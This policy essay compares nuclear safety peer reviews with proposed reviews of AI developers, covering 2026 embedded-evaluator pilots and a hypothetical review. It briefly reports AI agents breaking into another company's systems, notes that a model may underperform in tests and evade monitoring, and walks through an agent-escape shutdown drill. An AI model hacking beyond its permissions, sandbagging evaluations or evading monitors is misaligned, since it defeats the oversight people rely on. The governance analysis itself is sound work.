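Incident reporting is a good place to start. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private, and that countries would first need to agree on what counts as an incident. But reporting some incidents in detail would reveal what a company's models can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney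 general has since sued OpenAI, calling the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A rival who read a detailed account of the break-in would learn how well the agents can hack. Reviewers could leave out those details and ask who learned of each incident, how soon, and what the company changed afterwards.

Protecting weights raises the same problem as an IPPAS mission, because a published weakness helps an intruder until someone repairs it. The arithmetic is similar too. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the company limits the data leaving its servers to 10 megabytes a second. A thief would then need

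2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 200,000 seconds,

or about 56 hours, to copy them all. If security staff investigate every unusual transfer within a day, they have time to stop the theft. Reviewers could confirm that the limit exists and that staff respond in time, without ever touching the weights. Publishing the figures would tell a thief how slowly to work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop ways for third parties to verify such security measures, and cite nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent.

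Capability tests are the hardest part of AI safety practice to open. A good test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen has to identify the steps at which amateurs fail, and that information would help an amateur. The techniques that bring out a model's full ability in a test would also work for someone who wanted to misuse it.

### Why a model is harder to review than a reactor

The OSART team at Rajasthan in 2012 could judge fire doors and cables without knowing anything about India's warheads. The reactor endangers its neighbours through heat and radioactivity, while the weapons programme's secrets concern what happens to plutonium after the fuel leaves the reactor.

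In AI, the dangerous capabilities are also the ones that need to be kept secret. Someone could use a model that finds unknown flaws in software to attack a power grid or a hospital, and a military would want the model for the same reason. A reviewer who asks what the model could do if someone stole it, misused it or lost control of it is asking what a foreign intelligence service would ask. India could put Rajasthan on its civilian list and Dhruva on its military list, but a developer cannot divide a model this way, because the same weights may both answer customers' letters and break into networks.

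The problem also affects the safer subjects in the table. Precautions that suit a weak model may be useless for a strong one, and the value of a monitoring system depends on how well the model can evade it. Reviewers who are not allowed to know what the model can do are like engineers asked to approve a containment building without knowing the reactor's power.

The science of testing AI is also less settled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, one of Bucknall's co-authors, said the results become less accurate as systems grow more complex (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). AI systems also change faster than reactors. Chashma 1 was the same machine in 2004 and 2015, whereas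 a developer may replace its main model within months.

Reviews of AI practice are still possible despite this difference, but they can establish much less. An OSART mission examines how well a plant controls its main hazard, while an AI review that excludes capabilities examines the company's practices and cannot determine how large the hazard is.

### Ways round the problem

Developers could report whether a model crossed a threshold and keep its score secret. Several companies already make if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model shows a particular ability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. A reviewer could confirm that a model stayed below the threshold, or that it crossed the threshold and the protections were ready.

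Telling reviewers only whether a model's score crosses a threshold reveals much less than the score itself, if the host limits the number of answers. A score on a 100-task test can take 101 values, and one threshold divides them into two groups. But if reviewers could choose a new threshold after each reply, seven answers would reveal the exact score, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 cases. The host should therefore fix one or two thresholds in advance. A rival could still learn something from the date when a model first crosses one.

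A threshold also depends on honest and thorough testing. A company that tests carelessly, or whose model does worse in tests than it could, can sincerely report that the model is below the threshold and be wrong. Karnofsky describes the existing commitments as often vague and thinly justified, so a rival may also doubt whether the threshold is in the right place.

Vetted reviewers avoid this problem by seeing everything and reporting little. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, signed agreements giving it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Its British counterpart had already tested an Anthropic model in June and shared the results with the Americans. This arrangement works inside a country and between allies, who have other reasons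 to trust each other.

Rivals would find this method harder to use. Washington would not let Chinese officials test an American model's ability to hack, and Beijing would have little reason to believe American officials who said they had tested it. Reviewers from a third country might satisfy both governments. A Moroccan, for example, led the IAEA's security team at Karachi. These reviewers would still gain knowledge very valuable to a competitor, and both governments would have to trust them to keep it secret.

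Reviewers could also assume a worst case. An IPPAS team can ask how a plant tests its guards without first identifying a real group of thieves. Similarly, AI reviewers could ask whether a company could contain a model that is an expert hacker and ignores its instructions. The reviewers would learn nothing about the real model from this assumption. But it sets a very high standard, and a company with a much weaker model could reasonably refuse to pay for that much protection.

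Of these answers, the threshold is the most useful between rivals because it does not transfer the capability. It works better if reviewers accepted by both sides have watched the test.

### What companies and governments set up in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported. Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. Altman promised outsiders "employee level" access.

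OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive material, and the reviewers could not reveal on their own what it had removed (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the faults affecting its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, as a follow-up mission would.

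On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are more restrictive than the pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

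Some of these terms are better than those of an OSART mission. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish a list of the access it requested but did not get. The public has no such list for the missions to Rajasthan or Chashma. Apollo, with six people on site for four months, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

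Critics doubt that this amounts to what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme but notes that none of its four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission is serious because such checks are most of what an OSART team does and would disclose the least about capabilities. OpenAI has let evaluators it trusts examine its models and tests, which are the sensitive part, but has left its everyday conduct mostly unreviewed. One plausible reason is that findings about conduct embarrass managers, while a confidentiality agreement can protect findings about models.

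OpenAI's own staff may also hesitate to talk to reviewers. In October the company dismissed three employees for, in its words, breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A reviewer at OpenAI will need frank conversations with staff as much as an OSART reviewer needs them with shift crews.

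The table compares these pilots with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | Who can read the result | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilots, 2026 | Outside evaluators on site | OpenAI in full, the public in part | OSART, without the IAEA |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of 2025 | Each other's researchers | Everyone | WANO |
| White House accord, 2026 | An auditor or evaluator working with each company | The company's board committee | Neither |
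| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Nobody | – | Neither |
| California's law of 2025 | Nobody, unless the company chooses | Everyone, for the company's own account | Neither |

OpenAI's pilots resemble OSART missions in that the host invites the team, agrees the scope, clears the reviewers and expects a return visit, which Transluce plans for early 2027. OpenAI also approves the team, as the host of an IPPAS mission does. Unlike those missions, the pilots have no international body or common standard, and the host is a company whose evaluators hope to return.

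The nearest equivalent to a WANO review came in August 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some safeguards so that the tests would work, and both published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Neither company visited the other's offices, whereas WANO's reviewers watch people at work and keep their findings private.

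The White House accord of 29 September resembles neither service. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to work with an independent auditor or evaluator and to make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could pass quite different examinations. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and if they started sending staff to review each other, they would have something like WANO. OpenAI presents its November programme as part of its commitments under the accord.

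The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talks but not to any visits. In September they announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging practices fits the protocols Bucknall and colleagues thought easiest for rivals. The warning channel is closer to the 2007 India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear weapons accidents than to any safety review.

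Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Three days earlier, the US had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Nobody has announced a way to check that commitment, and a review that excluded military uses could not check it.

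State law could supply the authority that invited reviewers lack. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but the act as signed does not require them to hire any. The act is therefore more like the reporting duty under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, with fines added, than a peer review. California's lawsuit against OpenAI reaches further than any invited team could, because a court can compel a company to hand over documents.

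### A two-week review of a hypothetical developer

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose AI model to the public and has a separate contract with its country's defence ministry. A rival country with its own AI developers suspects the company of carelessness. The company invites a review, and an AI safety institute in a third country agrees to run it because no international body offers such reviews.

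A year before the review, the company and the institute agree that it will cover six subjects: staff training, emergency plans, incident reporting, release decisions, monitoring of the company's own AI agents, and protection of model weights. They exclude capability scores, training methods and the defence contract.

The institute sends a team made up of a leader and eight reviewers. Two reviewers have managed responses to computer incidents, two are security specialists and two have handled releases or monitoring at other developers. The others are a trainer from civil aviation and a former OSART reviewer. Nobody comes from the host's country or the rival's, but the rival may nominate two of the nine from countries that the host accepts. Everyone agrees not to work for a competitor for a year afterwards.

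**Documents.** A month before the visit, the company sends an advance package.

| Subject | Supplied | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Courses, attendance, exam results | Lessons on training methods |
| Emergency plans | The full plan and records of drills | Contacts at the defence ministry |
| Incident reporting | 60 entries from the past year, with code letters for models | Technical detail of any break-in |
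| Release decisions | Papers for the last four releases, marked "above" or "below" each threshold | Scores and test questions |
| Monitoring | The rules for raising alerts, a list of alerts | What the agents wrote and did |
| Protection of weights | Policies, and summaries of tests of the defences | The weights, network plans, unrepaired faults |

During the visit, reviewers work on the company's laptops. The laptops and notes on model weight security stay in the building. Reviewers interview staff from several levels without their managers present, and the company promises in writing not to punish anyone for answering.

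The team picks 15 of the 60 incidents at random and finds that the company never established the cause of four. With a sample that small, the share of unexplained incidents among all 60 could be anywhere from about an eighth to nearly half. To check whether the company left incidents out of the register, the team also looks there for 20 serious alerts from the monitoring system and finds that three are missing.

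The reviewers then ask for an unannounced drill. An alert goes out that an agent has started contacting outside computers, and the plan allows 30 minutes to cut it off. The alert takes 8 minutes to reach the engineer on duty. He needs 17 minutes to find a manager who may authorise the shutdown and 14 minutes to carry it out, for a total of 39 minutes. If the engineer could act on his own authority, the total would be 22 minutes. The reviewers have found this weakness without learning what the agent could do once it got out.

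Three months later, the institute publishes a four-page summary that lists the six subjects, the three exclusions and the access that the company refused. It recommends that the engineer on duty be able to shut down an agent, that the company find the cause of every serious incident, and that the company compare the register with its alerts each month. It also confirms that a written decision preceded each of the four releases. The institute leaves the drill times out of the summary until the company has fixed the delay, and sends the findings on weights only to the company's board and the national regulator.

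The leader and two reviewers return after eighteen months for a four-day follow-up. That interval suits a reactor better than an AI company, which by then has released three new models and replaced its monitoring system, so the company also publishes a progress report after six months. The reviewers repeat their tests on the new system. The drill now takes 24 minutes, and the reviewers grade the recommendation on it "resolved". The company has found the cause in 13 of 15 newly sampled incidents, which the reviewers grade "satisfactory progress". But four of 20 alerts are missing from the register, one more than before, which they grade "insufficient progress".

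### What a rival could reasonably conclude

The rival government learns that outsiders acceptable to both sides watched the company at work, that the company's emergency procedure was too slow but is now faster, and that its incident record is still incomplete. The unfavourable grade makes the rest of the report more believable, because a company that controlled the report would probably have left that grade out.

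A favourable review would justify only a modest change of opinion. Suppose the rival thought it equally likely that the company's practices were sound or poor. Suppose also that a sound company would get a report this good eight times in ten, and a poor one, which could choose the scope and prepare for a year, four times in ten. The chance that the practices are sound then rises from one half to

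0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = two thirds.

The review can't establish whether the company has a second, more powerful model for the defence ministry, which is probably what worries the rival most. The report would look the same either way. The defence work may also follow different rules, as work at BARC did after AERB lost its authority there. And the company chose what to show, as Pakistan did when it took the IAEA's security team to a reactor that no longer ran.

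The rival could still act on what it learned by treating the company's next incident warning as probably genuine but incomplete, and asking questions before assuming an attack. It could also invite the same team to review one of its own developers, which would meet the test for a gain in trust if its officials gave the first review as their reason.
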